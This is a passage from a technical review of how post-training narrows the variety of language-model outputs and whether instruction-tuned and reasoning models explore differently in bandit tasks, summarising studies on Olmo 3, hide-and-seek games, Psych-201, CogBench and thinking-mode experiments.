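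This is good evidence that raters favor typical text, but the size of the effect on a trained model is much less certain. The estimates use the average log-probability per token, while the exponent in the formula applies to a whole answer. For a 200-token answer, a λ of 0.57 on the average log-probability is equivalent to about 0.003 on the total, which would make the exponent 1.03 at η = 0.1. Even 1.03 can matter, because whole answers can differ in probability by many orders of magnitude, but the estimates don't support an exponent as high as 5 for long answers at that penalty. Typical answers may also be clearer or better organized, and matching on correctness doesn't remove those differences.

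A second test covered four preference datasets and five base models. The base models gave the preferred answer the higher probability in 52% to 62% of pairs, compared with 50% expected by chance. This test didn't match the answers for quality, so some of the agreement may arise because better answers are also more probable. One of the datasets used GPT-4 as the rater, so any bias toward probable answers isn't confined to people.

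### Asking for several answers at once

The paper's remedy requires no training. The user asks for five jokes with their probabilities instead of one joke. A model that always gives its most likely answer will repeat the same joke about coffee, but its most likely list of five will contain several different jokes. The researchers tested this on poems, stories and jokes with a range of commercial and open models, and measured variety by how much the answers differed in meaning.

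| Task | One answer per request | List of answers | List with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 11.4 | 18.3 | 21.9 |
| Stories | 22.2 | 29.6 | 34.7 |
| Jokes | 30.0 | 58.8 | 62.5 |

The full method increased variety by a factor of 1.6 to 2.1, but a plain list accounted for roughly 60% to 90% of that gain. Human judges, however, rated the variety of stories on a scale from 1 to 4 at 2.74 for single requests, 2.76 for plain lists and 3.06 for lists with probabilities, so for stories only the probabilities seemed to help. For jokes, the plain list again accounted for most of the gain.

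*No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found little advantage in asking a model for probabilities along with its answers. On simple questions with many valid answers, GPT-4o reached 93% coverage within 100 answers when the prompt just asked for all of them, and 87% when it also asked for probabilities. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model reached 92% without probabilities and 94% with them.

The method uses more tokens because the model writes five answers instead of one, and smaller models write worse when they have to produce a list. But a collapsed model can still produce a varied list, so many of the alternatives evidently remain in the weights after training, even if repeated requests for a single answer rarely bring them out.

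### Where Olmo 3 loses its variety

Some models lose most of their variety before preference tuning starts, so preference tuning can't be the whole explanation. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, measured this loss in 13 versions of Olmo 3, each with 7 billion parameters. The 15 tasks included mathematics, code, summaries, stories and contested questions. Each model wrote 16 answers to every prompt at a temperature of 0.6.

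The researchers measured semantic diversity by converting each answer into a list of numbers representing its meaning and averaging the distance between pairs of answers. They removed any thinking traces first, so the scores cover only final answers. The table gives the change at each stage in percentage points, with the base model's diversity set to 100%.

| Training line | Fine-tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Diversity left |
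|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7 | 93% |

Nearly all of the Think line's loss of output variety occurred during supervised fine-tuning, which involves no raters and no reward. This left little for DPO to remove. In the Instruct line, DPO removed another 23 points.

Karouzos and colleagues attribute the difference to the training data. The Think examples came from only two models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1, and a model that learns to imitate two similar models will produce a narrow range of answers. The Instruct examples came from a wider set of sources, and the results show that fine-tuning can also restore variety. The Instruct line's fine-tuning started from the fine-tuned Think model. Diversity fell to 38% after training on the Think examples, rose to 62% after the Instruct examples, and fell again after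 DPO.

The comparison doesn't isolate the number of teachers, because the two sets of examples also differ in format and content, and the Instruct examples have no thinking traces. Karouzos and colleagues are careful to say that the collapse varies along with the data. A cleaner experiment would keep the prompts and format fixed and change only the number of models that wrote the answers.

Other evidence suggests that the data is a cause. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) describes work by Hamilton and Mimno, who traced one model's tendency to write about a character called Elias and a lighthouse to 3,053 stories in its post-training data. It also cites a study by Liu in which fine-tuning preserved diversity but DPO reduced it. This pattern is the opposite of the Think line's and closer to the Instruct line's, so no single stage is responsible in every model.

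The outputs lost variety in meaning more than in wording. For story prompts, the Think model's score for variety of wording rose from 0.23 to 0.80, while its semantic diversity fell from 0.54 to 0.20. The stories were better, however, and a model acting as judge preferred them to the base model's more than 97% of the time.

### Reinforcement learning without fine-tuning

The RL-Zero models kept 93% of the base model's diversity on average, but the amount depended on the reward. Models rewarded for following formatting instructions kept 99%, while those rewarded for code that passed its tests kept 88%.

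This is hard to reconcile with the idea that the objective alone forces collapse. Olmo's reinforcement learning has no penalty for leaving the reference model, which corresponds to η = 0. At that setting, the answer with the highest reward should get all the probability, even if its reward is only slightly higher. But the formula describes the result of perfect training, and real training stops long before that. Also, when rewards are all-or-nothing, every correct answer gets the same reward, so the formula gives no reason to favor one over another.

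RL-Zero models also changed less in other ways. They solved 50% to 61% of the problems in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics questions, compared with 56% for the base model, 80% for Instruct and 93% for Think. Their stories were no better than the base model's. Some of their diversity therefore survived because training had changed the models so little. The result doesn't show that reinforcement learning could match Think's accuracy and still keep 93% of the diversity.

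### How much of the loss is just fewer mistakes?

A base model can look diverse because it gets a problem wrong in many different ways, and losing that kind of variety does no harm. To test whether this explains the drop in diversity after tuning, Karouzos and colleagues recalculated diversity using only correct answers, on six tasks where a program can check them. The drop did not disappear, so it did not come entirely from removing mistakes.

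The result varied by task. On IFEval, which tests whether a model follows explicit instructions, 83% of the drop in variety remained when only correct answers were counted. The figure was 57% to 64% in mathematics, 38% on MBPP, a set of short programming problems, and less than 10% on HumanEval, another programming test. So most of the variety lost on HumanEval consisted of wrong programs, while on IFEval the model mostly lost variety among correct answers.

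Losing correct alternatives can limit how much a model gains from repeated sampling. A common way to improve accuracy is to sample 16 answers and take the most frequent one, which helps only if the answers don't all repeat the same mistake. On GSM8K, this gained the base model 24 points and the Think model 0.4, though the Think model had little room to improve. Algebra problems allow a fairer comparison, because an RL-Zero model and the Think model with its thinking switched off both had an accuracy of about 49%. The RL-Zero model had twice the diversity among its correct answers and gained 15 points from voting, while the Think model gained 7.

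### Does thinking itself narrow the answers?

The Think model writes a long trace before it answers, so the trace might cause every attempt to reach the same conclusion. To test this, Karouzos and colleagues kept the weights the same and put an empty thinking block at the start of the model's reply, which made it answer immediately.

With thinking switched off, accuracy fell by 18 points on GSM8K and 32 on HumanEval, but diversity barely changed on most tasks. For stories it rose by 0.046, compared with a total drop of 0.34 from the base model to Think. The researchers conclude that the loss of diversity is in the model's weights and that users can't undo it by switching thinking off.

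That conclusion is well supported for this model's final answers. But the model had learned to answer after a trace, so an empty trace put it in an unfamiliar situation, and some of the remaining diversity came from new mistakes. The study also didn't measure the traces themselves, so the model could still be reaching similar answers through varied reasoning. The paper's claim that no change at the time of use can solve the problem goes further than this test supports. Switching off thinking didn't help here, but asking for a list has helped in other models.

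### Models that are too varied

A tuned model can be less varied than its base model and still be varied enough. Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, compare models with people instead. They calculate how often two independent answers match, then divide the model's rate by the human rate. If people split evenly between two options, two people's answers match half the time. A model that picks one option 90% of the time gives matching answers 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of the time, for a ratio of 1.64. The model is too uniform if the ratio is above 1 and too varied if it is below 1.

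Three of four small instruction-tuned models gave answers that were too uniform on three opinion surveys, with median ratios between 1.6 and 2.9. The fourth, Qwen3.5-2B, was close to the human level. But on programming problems, both Qwen models varied the structure of their programs more than people did, while both Gemma models varied it less.

With enough examples, further fine-tuning on human answers moved the models towards the human level, whether they started above or below it. With few examples, Qwen3.5-2B got worse, and its ratio on one American survey rose to 2.2. After about 3,000 examples, all four models were within 10% of the human level on every survey. In a simulation with an artificial language, networks trained from scratch on the smallest samples were too varied because they had not yet learned which tokens were more likely in the language.

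Skobelev and colleagues prove that the gap between the two matching rates can't exceed the square root of the KL divergence from the human distribution to the model's. A model that closely imitates the distribution of its examples must therefore have about the same variety as those examples. This fits the Olmo results well, since fine-tuning on answers from thousands of people pulls a model towards human variety, while fine-tuning on answers from two other models pulls it towards the variety of those models.

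### A narrow default and a lost ability

A model that always gives the same answer may still be able to give another when asked. In *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) tested whether training affects both the answers a model usually gives and its ability to give others on request. They used questions about everyday decisions with two reasonable options, such as one that puts the individual first and one that puts the group first. They trained models to favor one side, using fine-tuning, RLHF or DPO.

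As expected, the models came to choose the trained side by default, even on topics training had not covered. They also became worse at taking the other side when explicitly told to. Before training, they could nearly always do so, but by the end of fine-tuning, the Llama 3.1 model almost never could. With RLHF and DPO, this ability declined more when the penalty for diverging from the reference model was weaker.

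The models seemed mostly to have lost track of which answer went with which view, rather than to be refusing the instruction. When the researchers described a view and asked which option expressed it, the models usually failed on the same questions where they had failed to follow the instruction. A short round of training on this matching task raised the Llama model's success at both matching and following the instruction from near zero to over 90%, and mostly left its trained default in place. Some of that improvement may come from the similar wording of the two kinds of prompt, but it happened too quickly for the model to have learned the views from scratch.

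Dierking and colleagues' experiment shows that strong preference training can make alternatives hard to get from a model, even with a direct request. It doesn't show how often this happens in released models, because the training was deliberately one-sided and commercial models learn from a much broader mixture. Models answering in their own words also kept the ability to give alternatives for longer than models choosing between fixed options.

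### From varied text to exploration

None of these experiments measured how models explore when making choices, because the models received no results between answers. A separate test is needed to show whether tuned models also play games less randomly.

Sharpening a model's answers could make it explore more. Suppose a base model sees the record of two slot machines and picks the less familiar one 60% of the time. Raising its probabilities to the fifth power and rescaling them to sum to 1 would increase that to 88%, so its replies would vary less while it tried the less familiar machine more often. If it had instead picked the familiar machine 60% of the time, the same change would cut its tries of the less familiar one from 40% to 12%.

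## Do instruction-tuned models explore less than base models when they make choices?

Instruction-tuned models usually make more predictable choices than their base models, but it is harder to say whether they also explore less. Most experiments that compare a base model with its tuned version give the models nothing to learn about, and most bandit experiments leave out base models. The one older study that compares such a pair on a task with something to learn about found more random exploration after tuning.

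### Games that punish predictable players

West and Potts (2025), in *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, compared Llama 3.1 base with four tuned versions, at 8 and 70 billion parameters. Three are Tulu models from successive stages of one open recipe, which applies supervised fine-tuning (SFT), then DPO, and finally reinforcement learning. The fourth is Llama-Instruct, Meta's own tuned version.

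In their version of hide-and-seek, the model picks one of seven hiding places each round. The opponent is a program that reads the model's token probabilities and searches only the place the model is most likely to pick. In rock-paper-scissors, it plays whatever beats the model's most likely move. The best defense in both games is to choose completely at random. The table gives the percentage of rounds won minus the percentage lost.

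| Model | Rock-paper-scissors, 8B | Rock-paper-scissors, 70B | Hide-and-seek, 8B | Hide-and-seek, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfectly random player | 0 | 0 | 71.4 | 71.4 |
| Base | −21.6 | −15.0 | 33.8 | 51.0 |
| Tulu, SFT only | −25.4 | −21.3 | −18.2 | 6.2 |
| Tulu, after DPO | −34.9 | −34.0 | −50.0 | −30.2 |
| Tulu, full recipe | −40.1 | −33.6 | −55.2 | −33.6 |
| Llama-Instruct | −36.9 | −50.1 | −13.0 | −38.0 |

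Against this opponent, a model loses about as often as it makes its most likely choice. The 70B base model lost 24.5% of its hide-and-seek rounds, while Llama-Instruct lost 69%. The base model's most likely choice therefore had a probability of roughly a quarter on average, compared with one in seven for a random player.

The Tulu scores show roughly how much each training stage reduced randomness. In hide-and-seek, fine-tuning lowered the 70B model's score by 45 points, DPO by another 36 and reinforcement learning by another 3. In rock-paper-scissors, DPO lowered scores more than fine-tuning did at both model sizes. Example answers and preference data both contributed to the drop in randomness, as they did to the loss of variety in Olmo's Instruct line.

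West and Potts also found that every tuned model played rock-paper-scissors more predictably after a win or a tie than after a loss, while the base models showed no consistent pattern. Varying choices less after a good result than after a bad one would be sensible in a bandit task, and it is a weakness in rock-paper-scissors only because the opponent can predict the next move.

These games are hard to read as evidence about exploration, mainly because the model knows the rules and all the options, and no hiding place is better than another until the opponent chooses where to search. A model could be very predictable at hide-and-seek and still try the less familiar slot machine whenever that was worthwhile.

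### Random numbers, and an exception

The same models also had to pick random whole numbers from 0 to 10. When asked for one number at a time, all the tuned models favored 7, and Llama-Instruct picked it most of the time. The base models also favored 7, but much less. The tuned models' χ², a standard measure of distance from an even spread, was roughly ten times that of the base models or more.

Low entropy in the tuned models doesn't fully explain this. West and Potts raised each 8B tuned model's sampling temperature until its next-token distribution was at least as spread out as the base model's. The tuned models' numbers were still less evenly distributed than the base models', because much of the added randomness went to tokens that weren't valid answers. Raising the temperature alone therefore doesn't recover the base model's behavior.

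When the models wrote ten numbers in one reply, the result partly reversed. These are the χ² values, where lower means a more even spread.

| Size | Base | Tulu, SFT only | Tulu, after DPO | Tulu, full recipe | Llama-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B | 13.9 | 52.3 | 100.8 | 129.1 | 115.1 |
| 70B | 29.2 | 21.8 | 22.9 | 18.3 | 43.6 |

At 70B, all three Tulu models chose numbers more evenly than the base model because they avoided repeats. A truly random sequence of ten numbers from 0 to 10 typically contains about three repeats, and only about one in 650 has none. Every tuned model most often produced sequences with no repeats, while the base models most often produced sequences with three, which is close to truly random.

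West and Potts count this against the tuned models, which is fair if the task is to produce random numbers. But avoiding repeats looks like a rather good way to explore. If the eleven numbers were eleven untried arms, a player who never repeated an arm would try ten of them in ten pulls, while a random player would try about seven. The tuned models were less random and covered more options. The task had no payoffs, so the models weren't responding to uncertainty about them, but the result shows that a model can become less random without covering fewer options.

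Prompt format could confound all of these tests. West and Potts used each model's recommended format, so Llama-Instruct got a system message describing it as an expert at following human instructions, while the base model got plain text, sometimes with different wording. Format probably doesn't explain the whole gap in the games, because the differences are so large and consistent, but the study doesn't separate the effect of format from that of instruction tuning.

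### Predicting what people chose

Two larger studies control for format better, although they ask how well a model's probabilities match human choices rather than how the model plays.

Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026), in *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, tested 120 pairs of base and tuned models on 10,050 human decisions in repeated games of bargaining, persuasion, negotiation and two-player matrix games such as the Prisoner's Dilemma. They gave each model the game so far and recorded the probability it assigned to each option. With each model in its usual format, the base model's probabilities correlated better with the human choices than the tuned model's in 213 of 235 valid comparisons.

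They then gave both models in each pair identical prompts. The base models still won by 5.0 to 1 with plain text, and by 5.3 to 1 with the tuned model's chat template, which the base model had never trained on. The smaller ratios suggest that format may account for some of the original margin, but most of the advantage evidently comes from the weights.

Tuned models, however, predicted better in one-shot games, by 4.1 to 1, and in choices between lotteries, by 2.2 to 1. They also predicted better in the first round of the repeated games, before there was any history to react to. Shapira and colleagues infer that tuning moves a model's predictions towards what people ought to do, and that this stops working once people begin to retaliate or reward each other. Bandit choices also depend on history, but they involve no other player who could retaliate, so it isn't obvious whether base or tuned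 models would predict them better.

Psych-201 includes bandit data in its transcripts from hundreds of psychology experiments, which cover 208,021 participants and nearly 26 million responses. In *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026) used this collection to compare base and tuned models from the Qwen, Llama and Olmo families. In almost every direct comparison, the base model gave higher probability to the participants' responses than the tuned model did.

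The average difference was small, at 0.11 standard deviations (Cohen's d) for instruction-tuned models and 0.14 for reasoning models. But it has grown over time. For instruction-tuned Qwen models, it rose from 0.02 in the second generation to 0.04 in version 2.5, 0.13 in version 3 and 0.16 in version 3.5.

Chat templates don't explain the gap. Binz and colleagues ran their main tests without any template because this gave the best results, even for models that come with one. Adding the default templates made the tuned models worse, most of all in the Qwen3 family.

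They put the bandit experiments in a broad group called reinforcement learning, along with other tasks in which people learn from rewards. The base models had an advantage in every group, with the largest gaps in reasoning and psycholinguistics. But the results include no separate figure for bandits and no split between random and directed exploration.

### Why good prediction isn't good exploration

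Binz and colleagues score each model by its negative log-likelihood, the average of −log(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the person's actual choice. A lower score is better. Suppose people in a long Horizon game pick the less familiar machine 60% of the time. A model that gives this choice a probability of 60% scores 0.67, while a model that gives it 95% scores 1.23. But if the less familiar machine is the better choice at that point, the second model would play better than both the first model and the people.

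A tuned model could therefore do worse in this comparison just because it puts too much probability on its top choice. Binz and colleagues checked for that by counting how often each model's most likely choice matched the person's. In the example, both models would match 60% of the time, since both favor the less familiar machine. On the real data, the tuned models matched less often than the base models. So the tuned models sometimes favor a different option, rather than only sharpening the base model's probabilities.

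This is good evidence that tuning changes which options models choose, as well as how varied their choices are. It doesn't show whether tuned models explore more or less, because they could be choosing the unfamiliar option either more often or less often.

Conversely, a model can predict people well and play badly. In *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025) tested Centaur, a version of Llama 3.1 that its developers fine-tuned on human choices from 160 experiments, including the Horizon task. Centaur predicted human choices in that task about as well as a learning formula fitted to the task. But when the researchers let it play by itself, adding its own choices to the prompt instead of a person's, it failed to reproduce the effect of the horizon, which the task is designed to measure.

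Their explanation is easiest to see in a bandit task whose better arm changes halfway through. A rule that repeats the last choice predicts a sensible player quite well, missing mainly on the trials where the player switches. But when the same rule is used to play, it tends to stay with its first arm, because it no longer has a person's actual choices to correct it after each trial. On this task, Centaur predicted choices better than the ordinary Llama model but adapted less well when it played, and in some runs it never switched.

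### Tuned models that stick to one arm

Most of the evidence from actual bandit play comes from tuned models alone. Wang and colleagues tested DeepSeek, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 in a game where they looked for gold on Planet X or Planet Y. Each model answered with one token and played 200 runs of 100 trials in each condition. The researchers ran each model with four combinations of temperature and top-p (a setting that cuts off unlikely tokens).

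In one version of the game, both planets gave a reward 25% of the time. Under the strictest settings, 90% to 97% of runs were "stubborn", meaning at least 80% of choices went to one planet. DeepSeek and Gemini switched after 3% of their losses, and GPT-4.1 after 9%. The overall split between the planets was often close to even because some runs stuck to planet X and others to planet Y, so these figures matter more than the split.

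The models almost always chose X first. The prompt named X before Y, so Wang and colleagues treat this as position bias, though it could also be a preference for the letter. Whenever X happened to give rewards early, the models kept choosing it, even though their initial preference had no basis in reward. Experimenters can't use a fitted parameter to distinguish this from exploitation unless they swap the names and their order.

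This rigidity didn't reduce rewards in the equal-payoff version, because neither choice was better, although the model had no information showing this. In the other version, X gave a reward 75% of the time and Y 25%. The models earned up to 74.2 rewards per 100 trials, close to the 75 that always choosing X would earn on average. But the models tried the better planet first, which made the test unusually favorable to a model that doesn't explore.

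Wang and colleagues fitted a formula with a learning rate, which determines how far each result moves the estimated value of an arm, and an inverse temperature β. Average learning rates were between 0.09 and 0.22 when the arms had equal payoffs, and between 0.17 and 0.33 when the payoffs were unequal. β stayed at its cap of 5 even with equal payoffs. They interpret this as slow learning combined with almost deterministic choice. They first describe the β estimates at the cap as genuine, but later acknowledge that the formula could be wrong.

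It very probably is. Suppose a win counts as 1 and a loss as 0. An arm that wins a quarter of the time then has an estimated value of about 0.25, and an untried arm stays at 0. At β = 5, the formula gives a 78% probability of choosing the familiar arm. DeepSeek and Gemini stayed with their choice after 97% of losses. No permitted value of β can produce that rate from such a small difference in value, so the fitted β ends up at its upper limit.

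The formula has no term for repetition (ρ), and a strong habit of repeating the last choice would explain the data more naturally. A language model with that habit would be rigid without being especially sensitive to reward. The study does establish that these models rarely switched, because that finding doesn't depend on any fitted parameter.

Sampling settings had a limited effect. At a temperature of 2 with no top-p cut-off, DeepSeek still repeated its choice after about 85% of losses in the equal-payoff game. In the unequal game, Gemini switched planets after 32% of its wins, and its reward fell to 50. Zhang and colleagues likewise found no systematic shift in strategy when they varied the temperature. These results fit a distinction in *Can large language models explore in-context?* (2024), which treats temperature 0 as a test of a model's "deliberate" exploration and temperature 1 as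 a source of outside randomness that may or may not affect which arm the model chooses.

### Labels can matter more than payoffs

Not every tuned model is rigid in a bandit task. In *Semantic Bandits*, Austin, Suleman and Cheung (2026) gave three instruction-tuned models a choice between three arms worth 75, 50 and 25 points, and varied only the arms' names. The models could reason before answering, unlike those in Wang and colleagues' test. The table gives regret when the models were told they were playing a bandit, on a scale from 0 (always choosing the best arm) to 1 (always choosing the worst).

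| Model | Random strings as names | Best arm named "Highest" | Worst arm named "Highest" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 0.16 | 0.00 | 0.79 |
| OLMo 3.1 32B Instruct | 0.29 | 0.04 | 0.79 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 0.15 | 0.13 | 0.27 |

With meaningless names, Qwen and Gemini did about as well as UCB, the algorithm with a built-in uncertainty bonus, which scored 0.15. With misleading names, Qwen and OLMo mostly chose the worst arm. When the task was to recommend clothes instead, OLMo's regret with misleading ranks was 1.00, so it chose the worst arm every time, apparently because it relied on the name instead of exploring.

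The models also explored substantially more when the rewards were negative than when they were positive, even though the gaps between the arms were the same. Austin and colleagues suggest that the models evaluate rewards relative to a scale learned from their training text, so they treat a negative number as a failure. A classical bandit algorithm that only compares arms would behave identically in both cases.

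This study included no base models, so we can't tell from it whether tuning makes a model more sensitive to names. But the same model with the same payoffs went from near-optimal exploration to almost none when the wording changed. If an experimenter rewords the instructions to suit a base model, as West and Potts sometimes did for their games, the new wording alone could create or hide a difference between base and tuned models in a bandit task.

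### The conflicting result in CogBench

The study closest to the needed comparison suggests the opposite. In *CogBench*, Coda-Forno and colleagues ran the Horizon task on 35 models from 2023 and earlier, including Llama 2 70B and its chat version. Most of the well-known models they highlight showed little exploration of either kind, though nearly all of them earned more than people did. The exception was the chat version of Llama 2 70B, which showed more random exploration than both its base model and the average person.

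This result and the finding that tuning makes choices less random can both be true, because the two studies measure different things. CogBench ran the models at a temperature of zero, so the base and chat models would both have been completely predictable by West and Potts's measure.

CogBench's score instead comes from a regression across many different records. In games where the player has seen each machine twice, Coda-Forno and colleagues predict the choice from the difference in average reward, the horizon (whether one or six pulls remain), and the product of the two. The coefficient on the product is the score for random exploration, and reflects how much less closely choices follow the rewards when six pulls remain than when one does. For directed exploration, they use games where the player has seen one machine more often than the other, and the score is the coefficient on the horizon.

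A made-up example shows how a less noisy player can get the higher score. The percentages are how often each player picks the machine with the lower average.

| Player | One pull left | Six pulls left | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always noisy | 30% | 30% | 0 points |
| Noisy only when there is time | 2% | 17% | 15 points |

If a researcher fitted a single β to all of each player's choices, the player that is always noisy would get the lower value. But by CogBench's measure, that player does no random exploration, while the other does a lot. Tuning could therefore make a model more predictable overall and still raise its CogBench score for random exploration.

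It is uncertain whether that happened to Llama 2. At temperature zero, the chat model's apparent noise was some fixed response to the record that the regression didn't capture. This response might have been a useful way of trying other machines when there was time to benefit, or it might equally have been confusion caused by the different wording of the long games. The result also comes from one pair of old models, so although it is a reason to doubt any general rule that tuning reduces random exploration, it is weak evidence that tuning generally increases it.

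Studies also conflict on whether tuning makes models more like people. Coda-Forno and colleagues used CogBench and found that models with RLHF were on average 11.7% closer to people across ten measures of behavior. Binz and colleagues used Psych-201 and found that tuned models predict people's choices worse than base models do. CogBench mostly summarizes how a model behaves when it plays, while Psych-201 compares the model's probabilities with individual human choices. The studies also tested models from different periods, and the gap between base and tuned models on Psych-201 was close to zero in the older Qwen generation. Neither result shows which models explore well, because people are noisy explorers.

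### The comparison that is still missing

No published study appears to have fitted both β and an uncertainty bonus φ to a base model and its tuned version. CogBench includes this kind of pair but reports regression coefficients instead of these parameters. Wang and colleagues fit β without φ and test no base models.

Some papers seem to fill this gap because they use "base" to mean something other than a model without instruction tuning. In *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models* (Guiomar, Torre and colleagues, 2026), the "Base" group consists of models that had to answer with a single token, and most of them are instruction-tuned, such as Llama 3.3 70B Instruct. The paper reports that training regime explained 86% of the variation in success among 19 open models, but it defined those regimes partly by how a model answered, so the figure doesn't measure the effect of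 instruction tuning. The "base models" in Zhang and colleagues' study appear to be models with thinking switched off. Namazova and colleagues call their Llama models base models in the main text, but their supplement lists them as Instruct versions.

The missing experiment would not be difficult to run. A researcher could give the base, fine-tuned and preference-tuned versions of Olmo 3 the same plain-text bandit records, with neutrally named arms listed in both orders, and measure the probability each version assigns to each arm. The choice model fitted to these probabilities would need a repetition term, because tuned models often repeat their previous choice.

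Such a fit could also test whether tuning does anything beyond sharpening. In the softmax formula, raising every choice probability to the power c and rescaling them multiplies β by c and leaves φ and ρ unchanged. So if instruction tuning only sharpened a base model's choices, β would rise and φ would stay the same. A change in φ would mean that tuning had changed how much the model values uncertain arms, with a higher φ meaning that it values them more, regardless of how random its choices look.

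## Does thinking before a choice change how models explore bandits?

Language models usually favor uncertain options more when they write out their thinking before a choice than when they answer at once. This effect is easier to isolate than that of instruction tuning, because an experimenter can switch the thinking on or off without changing the weights. The contribution of reasoning training is harder to determine, since some ordinary chat models change in much the same way when the prompt asks them to think aloud. The extra exploration doesn't always increase the reward.

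### One success in 2024

*Can large language models explore in-context?* reports an early test of this kind, using GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 on a bandit with five buttons. One button gave a reward 60% of the time and the other four 40%. The prompt could include a hint about balancing exploration and exploitation, a summary of each button's pulls and average reward in place of the raw record, or an instruction to reason step by step. Combining these with two other options gave 32 prompt designs.

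Most of the designs failed. Usually the model settled on a worse button early, and in many runs it never picked the best one in the second half of the game. With a few designs, it was instead still picking every button about equally often at the end. Only GPT-4 at a temperature of zero, with the hint, the summary and a repeated instruction to reason, avoided both problems over 100 rounds.

Asking for reasoning was not enough by itself. With the most basic prompt, GPT-4 abandoned the best button in half of its runs whether or not it was asked to reason. The summary also helped in a longer test with 40 runs of 200 rounds, where GPT-4 abandoned the best button in 3% of runs with the summary and 12% with the raw record.

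The evidence is thin, though. Most GPT-4 setups had only ten runs, and GPT-4 didn't reliably reason when asked only once, so the comparison with the basic prompt may understate the effect of reasoning. The successful setup didn't get higher rewards than the alternatives either. On a scale where always picking a worse button scores 0 on average and always picking the best one scores 1, its median reward over 200 rounds was 0.54. The same setup with the raw record scored 0.65, and a greedy algorithm that always picks the button with the best average so far scored 0.60. The researchers judged the setups mainly by how often they stopped choosing the best button for good, because a player who does that can't recover, however long the game lasts. That measure makes sense for long games, but 200 rounds were too few for any advantage to show up in the rewards.

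### The same models with and without thinking

Zhang and colleagues ran a more direct test, since published in a journal, with newer models and human data. Their two-armed game lasts ten rounds, and each arm has a fixed average payoff drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 10. Their four-armed game lasts 300 rounds, and the payoffs drift. The human data came from two earlier experiments, one with 45 people online and one with 31 in a laboratory.

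The researchers prompted three chat models, GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and DeepSeek-V3, either to answer with just a number or to write out their reasoning first. For two reasoning models, they kept the prompt fixed and varied the amount of thinking, from low to high effort for o3-mini and from none to a large thinking budget for Gemini 2.5 Flash. DeepSeek-R1 has no such setting, so it reasoned before every choice.

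The table gives the results for the two-armed game. The fifth column shows how often each player would pick B in the earlier example, where arm A has an estimated value of 12 and an uncertainty of 2, while arm B has a value of 10 and an uncertainty of 5. These rates are based on the fitted values and leave out any tendency to repeat the last choice.

| Player | Thinking | β | φ | Picks uncertain arm | Regret |
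|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Number only | 0.21 | −0.26 | 36% | 13.5 |
| GPT-4o-mini | Aloud | 0.29 | 0.11 | 38% | 12.7 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Number only | 0.26 | −0.11 | 35% | 11.0 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Aloud | 0.30 | 1.67 | 71% | 15.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Off | 0.15 | 0.36 | 47% | 19.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | High | 0.45 | 1.10 | 64% | 15.7 |
| o3-mini | Low | 0.38 | 1.20 | 65% | 11.9 |
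| o3-mini | High | 0.42 | 2.56 | 91% | 14.1 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Number only | 0.27 | −0.22 | 33% | 10.9 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Aloud | 0.32 | 2.55 | 86% | 16.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Always on | 0.59 | 3.61 | 99% | 14.0 |
| People | | 0.44 | 1.08 | 63% | 11.3 |

In all five pairs, more thinking raised both β and φ, meaning that the models' choices became less noisy and shifted toward uncertain options. The change ranged from almost nothing for GPT-4o-mini to a complete reversal for DeepSeek-V3.

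At high effort, o3-mini picks the uncertain arm much more often than people do, almost entirely because its uncertainty bonus is larger. The fitted values imply that its choices are about as noisy as people's. If both arms were equally uncertain, o3-mini would pick the lower-valued one 30% of the time and people would pick it 29% of the time.

In one published trace, Gemini had pulled machine 1 twice, averaging −7, and machine 2 three times, averaging about −5.7. It noted that machine 2 looked slightly better but chose machine 1, writing, "Since I've played machine 1 less, I'll try it again". This reason matches the fitted bonus, though a model's written reasons aren't always the real cause of its choice.

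Some statistical evidence also suggests that φ describes a real habit. Zhang and colleagues compared how well different formulas predict choices they weren't fitted to. For DeepSeek-V3 answering with just a number, adding φ to a formula that has only β raised the typical probability assigned to the actual choice from 72% to 73%. The same addition raised it from 66% to 72% for V3 thinking aloud, and from 70% to 77% for R1. In the probit formula, which accounts for noise differently, the weight on relative uncertainty was also higher after thinking in all five pairs. Gemini 2.5 Flash is a partial exception. Its φ of 1.10 is close to the human value, but including φ barely improved the predictions.

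Zhang and colleagues describe the thinking models as more human-like, which is fair for some of the averages. However, they told each model in the prompt that it was "a real human agent", so the results may partly reflect imitation of people. People also differ from one another far more than repeated runs of one model do. The standard deviation of φ was 0.85 across people and 0.12 across runs of o3-mini at high effort. A researcher who used o3-mini to simulate a group of people would therefore find that nearly all of them explored in the same way.

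### Why exploring more can cost more

Thinking raised regret in three of the five pairs in the ten-round game. DeepSeek-V3 had the lowest regret of any player when it answered with just a number, and nearly the highest when it thought aloud.

One benchmark is a player who tries each machine once and then always picks the truly better one. This player pulls the worse machine exactly once, so their expected regret is the average gap between the two machines, about 11.3 points. People's regret was also 11.3 points. A player can do slightly better than this benchmark by not trying the second machine when the first one pays very well.

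When thinking aloud, V3 had a regret of 16.6, about 50% higher than the benchmark. Some of that could come from settling on the wrong machine, but its high φ suggests that it also kept returning to a worse machine to make sure it was worse. With only ten rounds, it had little time to use what it learned from these checks.

Longer games reward exploration more. When Zhang and colleagues extended the two-armed game to 300 rounds, thinking was again associated with higher φ and β, and the models in their advanced reasoning modes had about as little regret as UCB. So the same exploration can be wasteful over ten rounds but useful over 300. The study doesn't show whether the models adjust how much they explore to the number of rounds left, which the Horizon task measures.

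### Is it the trace or the training?

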